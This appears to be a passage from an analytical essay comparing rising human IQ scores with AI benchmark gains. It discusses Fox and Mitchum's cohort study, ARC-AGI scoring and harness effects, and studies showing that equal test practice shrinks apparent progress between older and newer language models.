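Fox and Mitchum (2014) removed that complication in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* with data from the Long Beach Longitudinal Study in California. They compared 511 people born between 1899 and 1920 with 723 people born between 1921 and 1940. Everyone was between 58 and 79 when tested, and only first test sessions counted, so practice could not affect the results. In the two tests, Letter Series and Word Series, people work out which letter, month or day comes next.

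An easy series is *aybycydy_*, where the *y* never changes and the other letters follow the alphabet, so the answer is *e*. In *abbacddceff_*, no letter carries over from one group of four to the next. The solver has to see that each group consists of one letter, a second letter twice, and then the first letter again, so the answer is again *e*. The letters *a*, *c* and *e* have nothing visible in common, but they share the role of "first in the group".

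Fox and Mitchum classified all 60 questions in advance by whether they contained an unchanging item and whether they required roles within groups. They then fitted a model with two abilities, which in simplified form is

log-odds of a correct answer = overall ability + weight × abstraction − difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The weight is 0 for a series like the first example, 2 for one like the second, and 1 for a series with only one of the two complications. Suppose two people have the same overall ability, but the second scores 0.3 higher on abstraction. They do equally well on questions with a weight of 0. On a question with a weight of 2 that the first person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the second has a 65% chance.

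The later cohort scored 0.38 standard deviations higher overall, or about 6 IQ points. As predicted, its members also had higher abstraction scores than people in the earlier cohort with the same overall ability (p < 0.001). The model had no information about birth years, so the difference between cohorts came from the answers alone.

Ten of the last 14 questions in Letter Series have a weight of 2, compared with five of the first 16. A cohort that worked faster, or guessed more readily towards the end, could therefore have appeared better at abstraction. Fox and Mitchum mention that many answers were missing. How much this matters depends on whether the model treated a blank as a wrong answer or as no information.

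### Scientific spectacles and guessing

Flynn argued more broadly that people in the early twentieth century mostly used their minds on concrete things, and that modern schooling and work gave their descendants "scientific spectacles", a habit of classifying the world and reasoning about abstractions. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a person without this habit might answer that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer scored as correct is that both are mammals. Fox and Mitchum quote a similar example from Flynn and Weiss, in which a child compares dusk with dawn. The child first thinks of getting up and going to bed, then of a half-lit sky, and rejects both before deciding that dusk and dawn separate day from night.

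The two accounts complement each other, since Flynn's gives a reason why the habit spread and Fox and Mitchum's predicts which questions should have become easier. In both accounts, people acquired a real skill, though one narrower than *g*. Neither of Fox and Mitchum's studies measured whether people used the skill outside the test.

Scores may also have risen because people acquired what *Rising Scores on IQ tests* calls a "specialized knack for taking tests". Olev Must and Aasa Must looked for signs of this in the Estonian results on the National Intelligence Test. The students of 2006 left fewer questions blank than those of the 1930s and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones, which is what more guessing would produce. With five options per question, a student who guesses at ten questions instead of leaving them blank gains two correct answers on average. If raw scores have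 a standard deviation of 7.5, that adds 4 IQ points. Examiners can correct for guessing by subtracting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, which cancels the expected gain.

Guessing explains less of the gain on the matrices. Each puzzle has eight options, so guessing at eight puzzles adds one correct answer on average, or about 3 IQ points given the spread of scores in Fox and Mitchum's younger group. Puzzles with many rules were as hard as puzzles with dissimilar objects but did not show the same gains. Guessing should have helped on both, because people leave hard puzzles blank. Fox and Mitchum's second study included only people who had answered every question, so differences in the number of questions left blank cannot explain its results.

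### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a high score on a task is evidence of skill, and that developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two programs reach 80% on a new kind of puzzle, one after three examples and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. This standard is stricter than that of IQ tests, which rely on the assumption that people of the same age have had roughly similar experience.

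A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver must find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, that every enclosed area turns yellow. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the puzzles assume only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Every puzzle is unique, to rule out memorising answers. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, keeps its scoring puzzles private.

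Early progress was slow. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters on a puzzle's examples before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models then made large gains by working through long chains of reasoning before answering.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined more rules in each puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists the best scores as of 14 May 2025. A version of o3 scored 53.0% on the first test and 3.0% on the second, and the winner of the 2024 competition scored 56.0% and 2.5%. According to the paper, scores below 5% are mostly noise, so neither had shown measurable ability on the new version.

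A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition, scoring 24% with a small model by using synthetic puzzles and test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes another common technique, the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the best score, 84.6%.

The foundation itself suspects that practice contributed. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Millions of such puzzles could cover the possible rules so densely that any new puzzle would closely resemble one the model had already practised on. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation believes this has happened with leading models, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think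 used ARC-AGI's numbers for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, but weak evidence of how much that raised the score, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019.

### A new format

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. Of its 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for the foundation's official tests, and 55 are private for competitions. The player sees a coloured grid and has a handful of possible moves, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The developers checked the games for overlap and judged a pair too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

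The score depends on how many moves a player needs as well as on how many levels it completes. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for one game, which in slightly simplified form is

score = sum over completed levels of (level number × efficiency) ÷ sum of all level numbers

efficiency = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Suppose a game has six levels, people need 20 moves for each, and a model completes only the first three, in 20, 40 and 25 moves. Its efficiencies are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, so its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) ÷ 21, or 16%, although it completed half the levels. Modest improvements can look dramatic under this scoring. A model that finishes every level in twice the human number of moves scores 25%, and halving its moves would raise its score to 100%.

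Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model at the release, scored 0.50%. That figure comes from an April revision of the foundation's paper. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The scoring may have become more lenient between the two figures. In March, AIs were measured against the second-best of ten human players, with no credit for beating that player, while the foundation's September results use the median of the players who completed a level. If the median player needs 1.5 times as many moves as the second-best, the same AI performance scores up to 2.25 times as much. That could explain the doubling of Opus 4.6's score, but very little of the later gains.

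ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Replays showed that the models often learned what a single move did but misunderstood the game as a whole, or treated an unfamiliar game as if it belonged to a genre they knew. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

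### What the model can remember

All these scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can see and remember. This harness keeps whatever notes the model writes but discards the rest of its reasoning between moves. Other harnesses retain that reasoning and summarise older material when it no longer fits in the model's context window.

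| Model | Standard harness | Fuller harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% (vendor's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning off | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They are the most reliable in the table because the foundation ran the tests on the semi-private games under both conditions. The second row comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the company behind the harness. That result is presumably for the public games, because the foundation does not release the others for general use. The first row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It shows a nearly fivefold increase, but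 the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions only a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

Chollet responded that developers may use general settings available to every customer, provided they report them, but not software tailored to the test. An earlier experiment with Duke University shows why tailoring matters. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

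Comparing scores from different harnesses can create or exaggerate a trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how that number spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the same harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

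Astra also learned the games more efficiently than people by the foundation's chosen measure, the number of moves. With the fuller harness and maximum reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But the standard run cost about $26,000, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 for a human participant. Neither figure counts what the model learned in training, as Chollet's definition would require. The foundation calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

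### Whether one ability explains both tests

A rough calculation can check whether a single general ability could explain the scores on both tests if each test's difficulty is fixed. In log-odds, 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 is 1.70 and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 is −5.29. If both tests have the same slope, a simplifying assumption, ARC-AGI-3 would be harder by about 7.0. That would explain the near-zero scores in March, since even a large earlier rise in ability would not have shown on so hard a test. But a model that scores 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 should then score 99.8% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas Opus 5 scored 88.3% at the same reasoning setting.

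The calculation has weak points. The two starting scores come from different models, and an ARC-AGI-3 score is not a simple share of correct answers. Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles may also have errors or ambiguities that keep every model below 100%. Comparing two models avoids most of these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored around 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, so ARC-AGI-2 barely measured whatever separated them.

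Practice with interactive games is one possible explanation for Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation showed the new format in July 2025, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), and added the 25 public games in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar games, although the company has not explained the gain. The article also reports results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, about level with two models it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. It stated the hidden rules before making a move in a game built from common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

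A player who states the rules before the first move is recognising a type of game, and that recognition comes from practice. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning switched off may also reflect practice, since the foundation had argued that dense practice reduces the need to reason during the test. But the model could still observe the effects of its moves and carry information forward. With the standard harness, it also did better with reasoning off than on the low setting, so the settings are a poor measure of how much thinking a game requires.

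Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, objected that one unusual game may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, the blogger derekjames reports that the model was the first to finish his private adventure game, which uses text and no grids. In *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, he says he audited the run and was satisfied that it was sound. But this is only one game, and he had changed the harness the night before.

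Both things probably happened. Practice with the format probably explains why scores rose so much faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, while the smaller gains on Witness suggest an improvement that carries over to other puzzle games. That improvement could still be narrower than general capability. The difference between harnesses shows how much these scores depend on keeping track of events over hundreds of moves. Astra wrote its notes in a compact notation that recorded positions, rules and plans. A model that learned to take better notes while training as a programming assistant would do better on ARC-AGI-3 but not on ARC-AGI-2, where there is little to remember.

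### Evidence that could separate practice from ability

The foundation already has the records for a test like Fox and Mitchum's. Before looking at scores, judges could rate each of the 55 semi-private games on how closely it resembles the public games or a known genre. If scores rose from 20% to 80% on familiar games between two models, but only from 10% to 20% on unfamiliar ones, that would suggest practice. If they instead rose to 75% on familiar games and 65% on unfamiliar ones, the gains would be hard to explain without a broader ability. The ratings would have to allow for difficulty, because unfamiliar games may simply be harder, and judges would need to know what the models had seen in training as well as what the foundation had published.

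It would also help to test the same models on a format that nobody has published, before developers can train on it. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this in March 2026, but models that did well on the older grids scored below 1%, which was too low to distinguish one model's ability from another's. A test easy enough for current models to score between 20% and 60% on the first day would be more informative.

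Developers could provide the most direct evidence by training two copies of a model identically, except that one never sees grid puzzles or small games, and comparing them on the semi-private set. The difference would estimate the effect of practice, and the unpractised copy's gain over its predecessor would estimate the rest of the improvement. Outsiders can approximate this by fine-tuning older and newer models on the same puzzles, which at least makes their recent practice more equal.

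## Old and new language models given the same test practice

Researchers cannot go back and teach the Norwegian conscripts of 1957 what those of 1993 had learned in school. They can do something close to this with AI models, because many developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with enough computing power can give an old model and a new one the same extra training before testing both. If the new model's lead disappears, it probably came from more practice with that kind of test.

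### Fifty-six models on two benchmarks

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran this experiment on 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They released a first version of the paper in July 2024, and the newest models date from June 2024. All 56 were base models, which have learned to predict the next piece of a text by training on a large body of text (pretraining) but have had no later training as assistants. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, which has multi-step grade-school mathematics problems.

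The study divides the models at November 2023 because at about that time some developers began to report mixing instructions and answers into the pretraining text, rewording documents as questions and answers, or choosing the mixture of text that led to the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They do not consider it cheating, and compare it with the altitude training of runners before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The practice can be deliberate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark questions, and by default keeps only the top-scoring 10% of the text.

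Newer models often had more computing power behind them as well, so the study compares models at equal pretraining compute. It estimates compute as 6 × parameters × pieces of training text. Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion pieces of text, used about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The newer Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces, used about 7.2 × 10²³, so the two should score about the same if nothing but compute matters. The full comparison fits this equation to all 56 models:

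accuracy = chance level + slope × (log of compute − threshold) + lead × newer + remainder

Below the threshold, a model scores no better than guessing, and the compute term is zero. The variable "newer" is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so the lead is how much higher the newer models score, on average, than older models with the same compute. The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

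The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer and older models differed by only half a percentage point on each benchmark, and neither difference was statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance level to well above it.

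The same training can help one model more than another if practice can add only so much to a score. In an invented example, the limit is 10 points. An old model with no practice scores 50, and a new model scores 60, of which 7 points come from practice. Thorough fine-tuning gives both models the full 10 points, so they score 60 and 63, and the new model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 3. The method depends on this limit, because if fine-tuning added 10 points to every model regardless of earlier practice, the lead would stay at 10.

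The GSM8K result is less precise than the half-point difference makes it look. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the part of the newer models' lead that practice does not explain at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is therefore compatible with a deficit or a lead of up to about 6 points. Most of the 19-point lead on GSM8K came from whatever the fine-tuning supplied, but several points could reflect other progress.

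After the fine-tuning, the apparent gain at a fixed amount of compute mostly vanished, but accuracy still rose with compute, so developers could still improve their models by using more of it. The equation explained 99% of the variation between models on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The newer models also had a practical advantage that accuracy does not measure. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run.

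### Multiple choice as a separate skill

The researchers used two other benchmarks to identify what the newer models had practised. ARC Challenge, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI, consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Evaluators usually score both by the cloze method, in which they check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was significant. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they scored MMLU by the cloze method, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8.

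The newer models had therefore become better at choosing a letter from a list, without necessarily knowing more. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives independent evidence that these are separate skills. It tracked when a model became able to handle different kinds of question about the same facts during pretraining. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it needed 868,000 for a negated form of multiple choice. In the factor model, practice with the format shifts the intercept of every multiple-choice benchmark.

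Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned some of the older models and compared them with unaltered copies. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger gaps than those between the newer and older models. A further round of fine-tuning for both groups reduced the differences to 0.6 points. This makes the case for unequal practice much stronger than the correlation with release dates alone would.

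### Memorised questions and fresh copies

Training on the test task is like practising with old exam papers. It differs from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions appear in the training text, as if a pupil had seen this year's paper before the exam. One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same style and difficulty and see whether the model's score falls. The table gives scores for four invented models, the first three of which have the same underlying ability.

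| Model | Original questions | New questions | New questions after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Memorised a fifth of the questions | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Practised on similar questions | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| More capable, no practice | 70 | 70 | 85 |

The second model scores lower on the fresh copy because it memorised a fifth of the original questions and gets only half of the others right. Practice helps as much with new questions as with old ones, so the third and fourth models can be told apart only by giving them equal practice, not by using a fresh copy.

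GSM1k, the best-known fresh copy of a benchmark, is a set of about a thousand new problems written in 2024 to match GSM8K. Several families of smaller open models scored lower on it than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. When each set has a thousand questions and a model scores around 70%, chance alone can produce a difference of up to 4 points, so a consistent drop across a family of models is better evidence of a real difference than a single low score.

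A later paper, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), ranked open models on GSM8K, on GSM-plus-mini, which alters GSM8K's problems, and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. The models came in nearly the same order on GSM8K and its altered version. The rankings on GSM8K and MathQA correlated at only 0.58, and the correlation rose to 0.91 after every model had practised both tests. Changing the format affected the order of these models more than changing the questions did. But a ranking would not reveal contamination that raised every model's score by the same amount.

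In June 2024 the company Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard of open models, partly because some models seemed to have trained on the old questions or very similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their comparison on five of the new tests, using the models they had already fine-tuned for multiple choice and mathematics.

| Benchmark | Content | Newer models' lead, in points | Lead after equal practice |
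|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 1.4 | 0.2 or less |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge, with ten options | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The leaderboard's creators thought contamination was unlikely on GPQA, because its publishers restrict access to the questions, and on MuSR, because it was still recent. Newer models still scored higher on both, but their lead vanished once old and new models had the same practice on other multiple-choice questions. Using recent or restricted questions had not removed the advantage of knowing the format.

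The leads on MMLU Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice material did not fit these tests well enough, since most of its questions had four options and MMLU Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, equal practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. That supports their suspicion, but about a third of the lead remained. Newer models may really have been somewhat better at harder questions, and practice on easy problems cannot rule that out.

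Outsiders can seldom check for contamination directly. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most developers publish no figures on how much their training text overlaps with the tests, and that others lack access to that text. A fresh copy of a test is useful because outsiders only need to be able to ask the model questions.

### Rankings after equal preparation

If models have had different amounts of practice for each benchmark, their rankings should also differ between benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, first released in July 2025, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined this with 61 open models from six families and 24 benchmarks. For each of the 1,464 model-benchmark pairs, they fine-tuned the model on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set, then gave it the separate test questions.

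They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked an average of 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before practice and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests that are supposed to measure similar skills, τ rose from only 0.55 to 0.84.

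A single dimension also accounted for more of the variation in scores after equal practice. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 70% of the variance before equal practice and 86% after it. Among the Qwen models alone, which come from one developer, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Scores on this component also rose with pretraining compute.

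Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making all models alike in some way. To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected encyclopedia articles, questions from online forums and research abstracts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. They measured how well each model predicted these texts before fine-tuning. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed at 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The order of the models therefore largely existed before fine-tuning, but unequal practice had hidden it. The agreement was weaker (0.51) for models with assistant training, which changes how a model handles ordinary text.

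On MMLU and GSM8K, practice inflated apparent progress at equal compute, much as familiarity with puzzles could inflate IQ gains. But once practice is equal, the remaining differences between models look more general than before, since a model that is ahead on one task tends to be ahead on the others. Newer models usually have more compute, and models with more compute tend to score higher on the shared component, so the part of the yearly gain that comes from larger training runs is probably the most general. This is an inference from two studies and not a result of either, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare models by release date. As with the positive manifold in people, a large first component also does not show how the average has changed.

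Some of the better agreement may also come from raising models' scores above chance. Many of the smaller models score near chance on a test they have not practised, so their order is mostly luck. In the earlier study, models needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining to rise above chance on MMLU, but only 5.6 × 10²⁰ after practice on 64,000 examples. Once models score above chance, their order is more reliable, so benchmarks would agree more even if all the models had started with equally little practice. The wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, also makes the first component large, as would giving the same battery of tests to six-year-olds and adults. But that range was the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot account for the rise.

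### Models trained to reason

Since 2024, developers have put much of their effort into training models to reason through problems step by step, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Wang and Heckel asked how much of the resulting gain in mathematics remains when the models have had equal practice. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that various groups had trained further.

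Their method starts with reinforcement learning on one problem whose answer they know, which teaches the model the expected format. The model then works on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It answers each question 32 times and receives a reward whenever an attempt matches its own most common answer. They avoid a large set of practice problems because the choice of set affects the outcome. When they fine-tuned one small model on a thousand examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

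The further-trained versions led the base model by 27 points on average before this preparation and by almost nothing afterwards. In another comparison, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.6% on MATH500 and a further-trained version scored 50.0%. After equal preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The base model must already have had most of the necessary mathematics to go from 0.6% to 40.5% with so little instruction.

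One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent advantage. It had been trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel conclude that this kind of training can improve reasoning in a way that practice does not match. The test may have understated the model's lead, because it limited answers to 3,072 tokens (short pieces of text) and models of this type often reason at greater length.

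The study has two limitations. Wang and Heckel took the scores before preparation from other groups' papers, so test conditions may have differed. The models also practised on the benchmark's own questions, although without answers. To check for overfitting, they prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and the two sets of scores were nearly the same.

### When practice teaches a real skill

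All these experiments treat the gains from fine-tuning as test preparation. That is reasonable for questions with lettered options, because the cloze results show that the newer models' lead depended on the format. It is more doubtful for GSM8K, because a model fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems may get better at mathematics. The older models would then have caught up by learning a skill that the newer ones already had, and the newer models' lead would have been a real but narrow gain in ability. Similarly, the fall in Norwegian arithmetic scores could reflect either a loss of skill or less preparation for the test.

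The evidence from reasoning models is stronger on this point, because one solved problem and the model's own majority answers contain very little new mathematics. The base model's large improvement therefore more likely came from using knowledge already in the model. But knowledge that a model can use only after special preparation is of little help to an ordinary user. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's potential, which equal practice reveals, from its performance as released, and recommend measuring both. Users can benefit from a rise in released performance even if potential has not risen.

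Equal practice also does not make a benchmark a measure of general capability. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should test for measurement invariance, meaning whether a test measures the same thing in different AI models, as psychologists do for groups of people. They note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A 10-percentage-point rise in accuracy therefore adds about 176 correct answers in law and 30 in chemistry, so progress in law counts almost six times as much toward the average, for reasons unrelated to general ability. Most of the 24 benchmarks in the ranking study are, like MMLU, multiple-choice tests, so the single dimension it found may be narrower than one that also covered programming, long writing or work with software tools.

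### Frontier and agentic systems

None of these experiments includes a frontier model. The ranking study used models of up to 14 billion parameters to limit its cost, and Zhang and colleagues add that some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning. The experiments also do not cover agentic tests, in which a model works through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Wang and Heckel leave those to future work, and note that their majority vote is unsuitable for programming because many different programs can be correct.

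Evaluators have equalised conditions other than test practice, such as the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses scores on 54 benchmarks for 16 combinations of a model and a harness. When eight models all used the same harness, the first component accounted for 73.7% of the variance. Across all 16 combinations it accounted for 67.1%, and the harness appeared as a second dimension. Some of the disagreement between agentic benchmarks therefore comes from the harness. The comparison did not equalise practice, because the models kept whatever practice their developers had given them.

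Developers train models on agentic tasks that resemble the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The test items include those of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. This is a careful check for contamination, but a model whose training tasks pass it can still have had much more practice at the command line than its predecessor.

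Researchers would need tasks separate from the test to give the older model the same practice, but Zhang and colleagues observe that many benchmarks no longer come with training data.

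## Whether the general factor in AI scores stays the same over time

Even when people tested together show a strong general factor, the gains between generations may not be gains in that factor. Scores on the Wechsler subtests correlate positively in every generation, but a single rise in *g* does not explain how much each subtest gained. Likewise, showing that yearly gains in AI scores are general requires finding a general factor, showing that it stays the same from one year's models to the next, and showing that a rise in it explains how much scores rose on each benchmark.

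### A general factor among several hundred models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used the methods of intelligence research to look for a general factor in AI scores. They took scores from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models in March 2024. Because many of the 3,862 entries were slight variations on one another, they used clustering and a comparison of names to reduce the sample to 591 models. The 12 tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

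The researchers had sorted the tests in advance into fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge, but a model with these four abilities gave no usable solution. The only narrower factor that appeared beside the general one combined reading with specialised knowledge. A strong general factor is less surprising given that nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU. The fine-tuning experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that practice at choosing a lettered option would raise scores on all nine.

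Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". An intelligence test should present unfamiliar problems, but language models learn from vast amounts of text that may contain similar ones. High scores on every test could therefore reflect achievement, as when a well-taught pupil does well in every school subject, though Ilić and Gignac leave this question open.

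The study's sample is close to a single cohort. The 591 models came from a larger set, and the middle half of that set, by date, reached the leaderboard within about 99 days of one another. The study is therefore good evidence of a general factor among open models of one period, but it could not show whether that factor changes over time.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) similarly found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. They analysed all the models together and did not compare release periods.

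They also gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices. Scores on it correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 among the six models that had results for both. A general factor from the usual benchmarks may therefore not capture skill at abstract visual puzzles. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.68.

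### Model size as a common cause

Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Kearns (2025) suspects that the factor is mostly a proxy for size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on the 19 subtasks of BBH, which include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. The logarithm of a model's parameter count explained 47% of the differences in that factor.

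His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size a cause of the capabilities and the capabilities a cause of the scores. In simplified form it is

capability = weight × log of size + remainder

log-odds of a correct answer = intercept + sum of (loading × capability) + remainder

The dominant factor disappears in this model, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Converting scores to log-odds split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. When Kearns fitted a version with the conversion but without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. This conflicts with his explanation that the change comes from removing a proxy for scale. The two largest factors in the full model also still rise with size. Two factors that both depend on size will usually correlate with each other, so a general factor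 could reappear one level above them, as *g* does above verbal and fluid ability in people.

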